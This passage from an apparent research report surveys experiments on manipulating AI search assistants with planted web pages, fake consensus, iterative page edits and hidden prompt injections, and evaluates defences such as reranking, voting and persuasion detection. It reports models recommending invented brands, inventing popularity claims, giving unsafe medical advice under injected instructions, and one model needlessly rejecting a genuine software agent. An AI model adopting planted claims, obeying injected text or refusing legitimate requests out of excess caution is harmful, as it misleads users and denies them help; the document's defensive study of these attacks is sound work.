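| Forged authority | One page that poses as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different kinds that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority and citation chain | An official-looking page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

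Some attacks that failed by this yes-or-no measure still changed the answer. Chen and colleagues had the judge score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the clean run. A shopper who reads such an answer gets a slanted comparison but no outright recommendation.

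### The same models in nearly the opposite order

All 12 models in FORGE were vulnerable to the three-page attack, with fooled rates from 13.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, an open-weight model from Mistral. Success rates in SearchGEO ran from 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most resistant model in one experiment was the most vulnerable in the other. Four models took part in both:

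| Model | Luo and Chen (FORGE) | Chen and colleagues (SearchGEO) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |

Several differences in design could be responsible. A list of five leaves more room for an unknown brand than a single recommendation on a legal or medical matter. In SearchGEO, a model could also look for more evidence when content looked suspicious. Language is a less likely explanation, because when Luo and Chen repeated part of their experiment in English, eight of the 12 models stayed within ten percentage points of their Chinese rates.

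The best clue comes from another part of FORGE, where Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with invented reviews instead of swapping a name. Eleven models recommended the fake brand more often than before, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less often. SearchGEO's planted pages were also entirely invented, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. Perhaps it is good at recognising promotional pages, and a genuine review with a false name lacks the signs it detects. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

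Zero successes in 264 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to suggest add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it, while Claude never did. But Claude's caution also led it to reject OpenClaw, or the idea of installing a skill for it, in eight of the ten scenarios when all the search results were genuine. GPT-5.4-mini had been almost as resistant as Claude in the main experiment, where 0.8% of attempts against it succeeded, so its low rate on health or finance questions didn't carry over to software.

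### What the model already knows

Restaurants were the easiest category to fake in FORGE, at 81.7% averaged over the 12 models, and phones and computers were the hardest, at 22.8%. Luo and Chen attribute the gap to prior knowledge. Information about existing phone brands gives a model some basis for rejecting a new one, but models have much less information about popular restaurants in Shenzhen.

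To test this, they asked six open-weight models the same questions without any web pages and compared the brands that each model named. For any two models, agreement is the number of brands that both named divided by the number that at least one of them named. If two models name five brands each and share two, they have named eight different brands, so their agreement is 0.25. Across the 15 categories, those with higher agreement had lower fooled rates (correlation −0.65). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because agreement between models is an indirect measure of knowledge and restaurants differ from phones in other ways.

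Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) compares how often AI models recommend invented companies and real but little-known ones. Fractl is a marketing agency that sells tools for improving how brands appear in AI answers, so it gains if clients believe those answers are easy to influence. It discloses this interest and has published its data. Its researchers wrote six search results, five about real competitors and one about a target company that was either real or invented. They ran 672 trials on each of nine models. When the prompt simply invited the model to use the results, six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56% to 65%, and Claude Fable 5 in 31%. All nine recommended the real little-known companies in at least 85% of runs.

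The highest figures are partly due to the question, which allowed eight names when the model had been given only six companies, so it could list the fake one without leaving out a real one. In FORGE, by contrast, a fake brand had to displace a real one from a list of five. Fable 5's result is more informative because it listed the fake company in 31% of runs, and in the other 69% it left the company out and told the user why. ConsumerAffairs reported that Fable 5 "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable, which overstates Fractl's result. When the prompt told the models to recommend only providers they were confident existed, eight of the nine listed the fake company in 4% of runs or fewer.

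When Fractl's researchers left a real company's page out of the search results, the nine models mentioned the company from memory in 0 to 17 of 48 runs. An honest shop that drops out of the results therefore loses most of its chance of appearing in the answer, even if the model already has information about it.

### How many pages, and where they rank

In FORGE, a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable open-weight models in 27% of cases when it was the first of the ten pages. When the same page was in second to tenth place, the rate was only 1% to 4%. These figures come from six open-weight models and three categories of digital products, which were among the more resistant categories. The rate rose steadily as more pages were altered, and the most vulnerable models were fooled more than half the time once three of the ten pages were false.

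Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of pages. The synthetic-consensus attack succeeded in 39% of cases when one source supported the claim, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Extra copies of one institutional page made hardly any difference. The apparent independence of the sources seems to have affected the model's answers more than repetition did, although one attacker had written all of them.

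The Brindlemoor calculation gives similar results with these newer rates. If we keep the same invented retrieval chances and use 39% for one planted page and 77% for three, the assistant would repeat the owner's claim to about 1.6% of people who ask about cheap drills and 62% of those who ask whether the shop is trustworthy. The older rates gave 2% and 68%. The owner's success would depend heavily on which assistant the shopper used, since both figures would be close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no SearchGEO attack fooled.

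Experiments conflict on whether a page's position in the results matters. Chen and colleagues moved three agreeing pages to the top, middle or bottom and found no significant effect, whereas Luo and Chen found that a single page worked only at the top. Fractl's results suggest that both findings could be right, because position may matter most when the pages give a model little else to go on. When all six descriptions were equally bland, the models mostly copied the order of the sources, but when the last source was a glowing review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved that company to first place in 35 of 48 runs. The newest model, Fable 5, again differed. It never moved the company to first place, and one of its answers included the caveat that the praise came from "a single review-style result rather than independent sources".

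An attacker may be able to reach the top of the search results by posting on a site that already ranks well, instead of building one. In more than half of FORGE's searches, the top result was on a forum, a question-and-answer site or another service where anyone with an account can post. The post itself would still have to rank, however, and Luo and Chen altered posts that already ranked. The post could be short. A Cornell Tech preprint found that 13 planted words could put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents, according to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*.

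### Claims and commands

Hidden instructions were the least effective attack in SearchGEO. On Gemini 3 Flash, false statements hidden in the same places worked eight times as often. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but not factual claims.

Caville and colleagues, who had also found plain claims more effective than instructions, promoted real businesses instead of invented ones. In their method, SIREN, an attacking language model edits a single saved page, checks where the target model ranks the business, and tries again, up to 20 times. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials across Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Only 12 of those successes came on the first attempt, so a single-attempt test would have missed most of them. The business never came first in 160 control runs with unedited pages. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in fresh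 sessions, the business came first in 94% of replays on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

In one trial, the attacker promoted a tour operator that Claude Sonnet 5 had initially left off its list. Broad claims of excellence got it only an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacker imitated the review scores that the model had cited for rival operators, and the model ranked the operator second, with the caveat that it "markets itself as" top-rated. On the ninth attempt, the model ranked it first and stated the made-up ranking as fact.

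All 124 trials used just four questions, with one business and one page for each combination of question and model, so the 50% is weak evidence about businesses in general. The attacker also saw how the model ranked the business after every edit. A real attacker could do the same by buying access to the same model and practising on saved pages. Practising on a stronger model might also help. On the one question that allowed a comparison in both directions, edits developed against Sonnet worked on Haiku in every replay, while those developed against Haiku worked on Sonnet in only 17.5% of replays.

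Commands worked much better in a medical experiment. Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and chatbots in 12 clinical scenarios for *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). In each scenario, hidden instructions promoted an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. For the most dangerous treatments, the instructions came with invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small models, with and without the instructions, for a total of 216 conversations.

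The models recommended the treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with instructions (94.4%) and made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of the 108 conversations without them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended the treatment every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient asked about safety, 69% of the conversations still contained the bad advice. In a smaller follow-up with the thalidomide scenario, the attack succeeded in five of five attempts each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

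Lee and colleagues inserted the instructions into the patient's own messages, which a web page could not have done. In the follow-up, they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that altered a message before it was sent. The model therefore received the attacker's words as the user's, and developers train models to follow the user. An attacker would need to compromise the browser or other software between the patient and the model. The difference between 94.4% here and 0.3% for hidden instructions in SearchGEO is probably largely because these instructions arrived in the user's messages, although the three main models were also older than those in SearchGEO.

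### Reasoning and invented praise

Luo and Chen found that two small open-weight models were easier to fool with a nonexistent brand when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, even though the reasoning should have given them a chance to notice that the brand didn't exist. They gave each model the same 225 requests with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the rate at which the models were fooled by 18 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

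The reasoning texts suggest why. In most cases where the model was fooled, the text was short and the model took the planted pages more or less at face value. When a model mentioned the fake brand and then rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long. A little reasoning mainly drew the model further into the false evidence. Only the comparison between reasoning on and reasoning off is a controlled test, so the link with length could arise simply because a model writes more when it has found a problem to discuss. Larger models may also reason more effectively than these two did.

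Fooled models also added praise that was not in the altered pages. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described an invented brand as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities", a reference to a Chinese technology forum. Across the experiment, such phrases appeared between 1.5 and 11 times as often in fooled answers as in the others. Invented popularity looks to a shopper like separate evidence for the product, and it could make people more likely to act on the answer. These experiments did not measure that effect, because no one in them was buying anything.

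### Pages that search engines had to find

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He had made up the contest and some of the competitors. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), and within a day Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches on the subject, which made it easy to dominate.

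Commercial products both retrieved Germain's page and adopted its claim, which a test on a frozen set of pages cannot demonstrate. The published accounts don't give the number of times he asked or how often the claim came back, so there is no success rate. In May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to state that they also cover generated answers. PPC Land reported that Google described the change as a clarification of existing rules.

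Ahrefs ran a more elaborate live test. The company sells tools for monitoring how brands appear in search and AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that brands need monitoring. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and built it a website. Before planting any false stories, he put 56 questions to eight AI products. Many of the questions assumed something false, such as a celebrity endorsement. Perplexity got about 40% of them wrong, partly because it confused the company with the phone maker Xiaomi. This baseline helps readers avoid blaming all of the later errors on manipulation.

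Next he added an official FAQ to the company's website and published three false accounts, on a blog, Reddit and Medium. These contradicted the FAQ and one another. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted details in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude never used any of the pages and kept answering that the brand didn't exist. The Medium article was the most effective of the three false accounts. It debunked the blog's more obvious lies and then presented new ones as corrections, and five of the eight products relied on it over the official FAQ.

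Makosiewicz concludes that AI search favors the most detailed story, even if it is false. Search Engine Journal objected that the models weren't choosing between truth and lies. The false accounts supplied names and numbers, while the official page mostly denied things or declined to give details, and many of the questions asked for specifics. The objection limits what the test can show about how models judge truth, but it matters less for fraud, because an impostor can invent the details people ask about, which a careful company often won't publish.

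At first, Gemini often didn't treat the brand as real because it couldn't find the company, although Google had indexed the website weeks earlier. Once the other accounts were online, Gemini confidently described the company's workshop and founder. Pages on well-known sites were evidently enough to get the company into an answer, while being in a search engine's index was not.

A medical researcher in Sweden, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, ran a similar test that didn't involve a product. She made up an eye disease, bixonimania, and uploaded false papers about it to a preprint server, which publishes research before peer review. Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease by April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) also lists ChatGPT and Gemini among the chatbots that repeated it.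 The papers also fooled three researchers in India, who cited them in an article that a journal published and later retracted, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

### Subjects on which true pages compete

Before the experiments, no one had written anything about Germain's contest, the paperweight company or the eye disease, so no independent page could contradict the false ones. The tests show what can happen in a data void, but they provide little evidence about a question like "best cordless drill".

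A few live tests come closer to contested subjects, though the sources for them are weak. The marketing vendor Dataiads describes a test with an invented deodorant, Morrowen, supported by a website and one essay. After a month, ChatGPT named it first in all four answers to two very specific questions, while Claude and Gemini never mentioned it. On 13 broader questions, an established brand, Native, came first in 99 of 180 answers, and Morrowen did not displace it. With web browsing switched off, ChatGPT never mentioned Morrowen, so the effect came from retrieval, not training.

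Invented experts with planted press coverage also failed against real competition. None of the nine models tested recommended them as authorities, according to Kalicube's *Authoritas Asked 9 AI Models Who to Trust*, a marketing firm's account of another firm's test. But a search marketer reported in Search Engine Land that he published his own list of the best search-marketing agencies in Sydney, included his personal website, and saw the site appear in AI answers within two weeks. He acknowledges that his link to StudioHawk, an established agency, may have helped. A real business with a good reputation needs only a little extra promotion, unlike an invented one, which has no other trace to support it.

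Set side by side, the designs look like this:

| Experiment | How the planted text reached the model | What competed with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, by Luo and Chen | Researchers altered the top three pages | Seven real pages | 13.3% to 73.8% fooled, by model |
| SearchGEO, by Chen and colleagues | Researchers inserted one or three results | Seven to nine real results, plus further searches | 0.0% to 31.4% success, by model |
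| SIREN, by Caville and colleagues | Researchers edited one saved page | The other saved pages, with real rivals | First place in 62 of 124 trials |
| Invented companies, by Fractl | Researchers wrote all six results | Five results about real companies | 31% to 100% recommended, by model |
| Medical advice, by Lee and colleagues | Researchers altered the user's message | The model's own knowledge | 94.4% success on three small models |
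| Hot-dog title, by the BBC's Germain | A live search found it | Practically nothing | Three of four named AI products repeated it |
| Paperweight company, by Makosiewicz | A live search found it | One official page by the same author | 37% to 39% of answers from Gemini and Perplexity |

Fractl wrote its own search results, so its figures don't measure whether a page promoting a fictional company would reach an assistant, as Fractl acknowledges. The figures in every row above the last two have the same limitation. Readers also can't multiply the share of questions for which a page is retrieved in the live tests by an adoption rate from a frozen set, because Germain and Makosiewicz chose subjects on which retrieval was unusually easy, while the frozen sets mostly concern products with plenty of genuine coverage.

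All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Fractl found that newer models were more sceptical, and Fable 5 was the newest it tested. The trend is less clear in other studies. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3.5 Flash was misled less often overall than its predecessor (25.8% against 31.4%), but the citation chain misled it more often (75% against 66%). In FORGE, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and Chen have released their benchmark and code, so other researchers can run the same 225 requests on current models.

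## Experiments on defences

An operator can defend an AI search assistant at several points between the search and the answer, but each defence works only against certain attacks. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages helps only if the attacker's page contains them. Filtering pages by how they are written works only if manipulated pages are written differently from honest ones, and comparing pages with one another works only if most of the relevant pages are honest.

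### Keeping instructions apart from data

The usual defence against indirect prompt injection is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a tool such as web search has no authority. Developers train the model on examples in which the sources conflict, such as a request to summarise a page that tells the model to do something else, and reward it for summarising the page. Operators can also mark untrusted text, either with a label at each end or throughout, with an unusual character between the words. With both methods, the model still receives instructions and data through the same channel. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text often matters more than its role tag, although Khodayari and colleagues saw less compliance when a page kept its structure.

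A separate detector can check for injections. It may be a second model that reads each page before the assistant does, or a probe that looks for signs of an injection in the assistant's internal activations. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reports that Anthropic's Boris Cherny has said attacks on Claude Opus 5 almost never succeed when the company combines the model's training with such probes and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent.

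Even without those extra layers, attacks now rarely succeed. Anthropic tested Opus 5 for its system card, the safety report published with a new model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It released Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

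Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The Gray Swan result allows a rough estimate of the rate per attempt. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 0.13% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0013)¹⁵ ≈ 0.02

An attack on a web page is tried again each time an assistant reads the page, so if the page is read 10,000 times, the attack would succeed about 13 times. The real number could be much lower, because a page that fails once against a model will probably keep failing. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. That is consistent with the proof by Pant and colleagues, which rules out guaranteed protection but not a very low rate of successful attacks.

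### Planted content gives the model nothing to disobey

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would use Brindlemoor's flattering pages as evidence about the shop. The SearchGEO experiment suggests that such a separation would help little against this kind of manipulation. Chen and colleagues tried six attacks equally often, and only one was written as an instruction. It succeeded 0.3% of the time across 13 models. If that figure fell to zero, the average success rate for all six attacks would fall from 13.35% to 13.30%.

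Injection detectors have the same gap. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these detectors look for instructions that hijack the model's task. A seller who wants to be recommended doesn't need to hijack it, because the task is to choose the best product, and product descriptions are supposed to influence that choice.

An assistant trained to distrust claims on web pages, as well as commands, would still have to decide which claims to believe in order to answer questions from the web. Ranking by source doesn't help with that, because all the pages come from the same search tool and have the same rank. Separating commands from content is still useful, because an injected command can make an agent send out private data or save a false memory. But to stop planted content, the assistant needs some way to judge the pages themselves.

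### Judging how a page is written

One common check measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)])

The jumbled strings that optimisation tends to produce have much higher perplexity than fluent sales copy. When Yu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on persuasive attacks, it caught 3% to 5% of them. A language model that screened for harmful content caught fewer than 1%, because promotional text such as a glowing review of a car part contains nothing harmful.

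Their own system, SCI-Defense, looks for persuasion. A language model scores each text from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof (such as "everyone buys this"), urgency, comparisons that run down competitors, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. Let s₁ to s₅ be the scores, m the highest of them, and w₁ to w₅ fixed weights that add up to 1. The overall score is:

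S = max(w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅, b(m)), where b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m ≥ 0.65, and 0 otherwise

The system flags a text when S is at least 0.55. A listing that scores 0.8 for disparaging competitors and 0 on everything else has a weighted sum of 0.16, but b(0.8) is 0.59. The system therefore flags it and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. One forceful device is enough to get a text flagged, and the operator can tell the seller which one it was. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and for text that inflates its relevance to the query.

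Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks made with CORE, a published method that adds invented reasoning or customer reviews to a text and revises them until the target ranks first or five rounds have passed. The attacks raised the share of targets in the top three from 17% to 57%, and SCI-Defense cut it to 6.7%. It detected 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks. On Amazon listings the rates were 98% and 100%, but on passages from the web, which are closer to what a search assistant reads, they were only 50% and 77%. One small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and scored the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses the system.

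SCI-Defense also misses some rewrites that manipulate without making an argument. It caught 70% of those that added invented expert quotations, but only 2% to 3% of those that added made-up statistics or used a more confident tone. Such rewrites hardly changed a listing's position in this test, so missing them did little harm. They may matter more when an assistant chooses which sources to cite.

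SCI-Defense had a false positive rate of 1.2%, but nearly all listings in a real catalogue are presumably honest, so most of the listings it flags could be honest too. In a hypothetical catalogue of 100,000 listings, 500 of them manipulated, it would flag about 465 manipulated listings and 1,194 honest ones, so 72% of the flagged listings would be honest. In a smaller comparison, two simpler defences stopped roughly as many attacks but pushed more honest items out of the top three. Rewriting every listing in neutral language pushed out 4.0% of honest items and cutting each listing to 500 characters pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

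### Demoting pages written to please the model

Li and colleagues built a defence, GEO Defender, against attackers who rewrite a page to suit a model's preferences without adding anything false. It works first on the reranker and then on the model that writes the answer.

For the reranker, they start from an existing open model and train a small add-on. Each training example contains an honest page, a rewritten version of that page, and another honest page on the same subject. Let P₀(d) be the probability that the original reranker assigns to page d among the candidates, and P(d) the probability after training. The training acts on the change between them:

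r(d) = log(P(d) / P₀(d))

The add-on learns to give both honest pages a higher r than the rewritten one. Training also penalises the squared difference between the two honest pages' r values. This makes the add-on less likely to promote one honest page over the other, which largely preserves the original judgement of relevance.

Some rewritten pages still get through, so the second part gives the answering model written rules about using sources. Another language model produces these rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that relied on it or rejected good sources. The rules go into the prompt, so an operator can use them with a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

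Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616 others, each with nine untouched pages and one rewritten page. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a supporting source. They also measured how much honest evidence each answer used, as a percentage of the amount in an answer written from unaltered results:

| Defence | Attack success, average of five models | Honest evidence used, average | Attack success, GPT-5.5 | Honest evidence used, GPT-5.5 |
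|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 47.0% | 83.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 rely less on all sources, including honest ones. GEO Defender did far better, but its high average for use of honest evidence is partly due to two models that used more of it than they had with unaltered results. On GPT-5.5, the new reranker alone cut attack success to 10.1%, while answers used 98.8% as much honest evidence as before. The written rules alone cut attack success to 10.4%, but use of honest evidence fell to 78.0%. An operator worried about losing evidence from honest sites might reasonably install only the reranker.

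The test counts every rewritten page as an attack, although the rewriting adds nothing false. An honest tool shop that follows common marketing advice and pays a marketer for the same kind of rewriting would presumably also drop in the ranking, since a reranker can't detect intent.

### Letting the pages outvote one another

A planted page can be well written and still disagree with every other page on the subject. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this disagreement as the basis for a defence called RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each page separately, rather than from all the pages in one context, so a planted page can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG then combines the separate answers. In one version, it counts the keywords in them and writes the final answer from those that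 appear often enough.

Suppose that a shopper asks whether Brindlemoor delivers what it sells, and the assistant retrieves five pages. A simple majority vote would go like this:

| Pages retrieved | "Yes" | "No" | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted page and four customer complaints | 1 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Three planted pages and two customer complaints | 3 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| One planted page and four that only list the shop's address | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

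One planted page loses to four complaints, but three planted pages beat two complaints. In the last row, most of the pages are honest, but none of the honest ones helps answer the question, so a single planted page wins. Xiang and colleagues therefore require the honest pages that help answer the question to outnumber the malicious ones. An operator could require at least two matching answers, but then the last shopper would get no answer.

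The effect on Brindlemoor's two questions is very uneven. With the retrieval chances invented earlier, and assuming that a vote always rejects one planted page and always accepts three, the chance that the assistant repeats the owner's claim changes as follows:

- **Cheap drill:** from 2% to 0.1%.
- **Is Brindlemoor trustworthy?** From 68% to 70%.

When an attack is already unlikely to succeed, voting makes success twenty times less likely. In the data void, however, voting slightly helps the owner, whose three planted pages succeed every time with voting, up from 84% of the time without it.

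Xiang and colleagues tested the defence RobustRAG with one malicious page among ten retrieved. It cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. For some questions, they could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious page contained. Such proofs are valuable because attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed tests suggest. With a small open model, they could prove this for 38% of the questions in one collection, while the system answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. With five malicious pages out of ten, they could prove it for none. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with RobustRAG.

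Later systems refine the vote but still need honest pages to predominate. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare small groups of pages. They turn each group into an embedding, find the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and pass the group at its centre to the model. With K pages, e of them planted, and groups of n, the method requires:

C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

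Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n pages from K. Five pages form ten groups of two. One planted page leaves six groups clean, which is enough, but two planted pages leave only three. This condition is stricter than that of a simple vote, which can survive two planted pages out of five. In one test, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a much larger share would be too expensive for an attacker. That is plausible for a popular subject, but the owner of Brindlemoor can fill most of the results about it with a few pages.

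### Reputation, corroboration and the honest newcomer

A vote that counts every page equally doesn't account for differences in how trustworthy the sources are. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use search rank as a rough measure of reputation, since search engines have been refined for more than two decades to demote spam. Their system answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages that don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. In their example with five pages, two of them corrupted, two sets of three pages tie and the system chooses between them by rank.

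The defence worked well when one page in ten was malicious. Shen and colleagues placed an injected instruction in the top-ranked page and had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the Natural Questions collection. The attack cut accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2% without the defence, but only from 66.0% to 59.6% with it. When the malicious page was ranked tenth, accuracy with the defence was 65.4%. Planted falsehoods gave similar results. Shen and colleagues also prove that, if at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of keeping a malicious page shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows.

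Checking a source's reputation and whether other sources corroborate it can stop planted content that would get past a defence that separates instructions from data. These checks work best on questions with one right answer and plenty of reliable pages. They work less well on a request for a cheap drill, because honest pages recommend different shops. A planted page that recommends Brindlemoor may differ from the honest pages no more than they differ from one another, and a checker that treated every difference as a contradiction would reject good pages too.

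Search rank is also a poor guide to who wrote a page, because anyone with an account can post on many of the sites that rank well. Agreement between pages is no more reliable when one person wrote them all, as in SearchGEO's most successful attacks, and checks on content alone can miss a group of accounts that work together. Comparing retrieved pages also cannot remove a falsehood that the model absorbed in training, so developers have to filter it out earlier.

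In a data void, the best available answer may be to admit that the evidence is thin. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) writes its answers only from claims that earlier steps have verified. It instructs the model to acknowledge disagreement between claims and to say when they are insufficient. Its evaluation counts even a hedged endorsement, such as "some studies suggest", as a success for the attacker. For Brindlemoor, this approach could produce a useful warning that no independent source has confirmed the shop's claims.

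An honest shop that opened last month would get the same warning. With a website, perhaps a friendly blog post, and no independent reviews, it would look just like Brindlemoor to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly cautious about OpenClaw and its add-ons, even when all the search results were genuine. If assistants recommend only what others have already vouched for, new businesses will struggle to attract the customers who could review them.

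## Measurements of hidden instructions on the web

Most of the experiments described so far used pages that researchers had written or altered. Khodayari and colleagues instead looked for instructions to AI systems that other people had put online. Their count allows a rough estimate of how often a model would come across such instructions, although it covers only those in familiar wording.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

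The researchers' main source was Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages each month. They processed about half of the October 2025 release, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They built a list of 3,963 search phrases by collecting wording from published attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and swapping in synonyms. They then used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search each page for all the phrases in a single pass.

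Many pages that contain such a phrase are harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same wording. Two reviewers sorted the matches, grouping near-identical ones, and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system rather than descriptions of such instructions. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl (43%). The reviewers automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display.

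The remaining 3,312 instructions in the collection came from Censys and Shodan, the two services that scan internet-connected machines. There the researchers searched directly for known phrases, so these results help to show what the instructions look like but not how common they are. For prevalence, only the Common Crawl figures count:

- **Instructions:** 12,075 ÷ 1,200 million addresses ≈ 10 per million
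- **Pages with at least one:** 9,676 ÷ 1,200 million addresses ≈ 8 per million
- **Hosts with at least one:** 285 ÷ 24.8 million hosts ≈ 11 per million

Dividing the combined total of 2,042 hosts by 24.8 million would give 82 per million, about seven times too many.

Site operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that customers write and a platform hosts, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 2% were in comments and other posts by users, so strangers rarely seem to plant instructions on someone else's site, at least in the wording the researchers searched for.

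Hidden instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, so a search assistant that favours well-known sites would encounter them less often than the average suggests. However, attackers can also try to raise their sites' search rankings, as they did in a payment scam documented by Zscaler and reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

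Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an instruction. But they started from pages that still had one in October 2025, so this figure excludes pages whose instructions had been removed by then. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions embedded in page elements had disappeared, in some cases because a job listing had closed.

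### What the instructions ask for

The researchers grouped instructions with similar meanings and labelled each group by its apparent aim. Some instructions have more than one label, so the rows add up to more than the total of 15,387:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
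| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a person, product or page | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Many of these instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. One author tells AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Some employers use job advertisements to tell any AI system that writes an application to include a particular phrase, so that they can spot AI-written applications.

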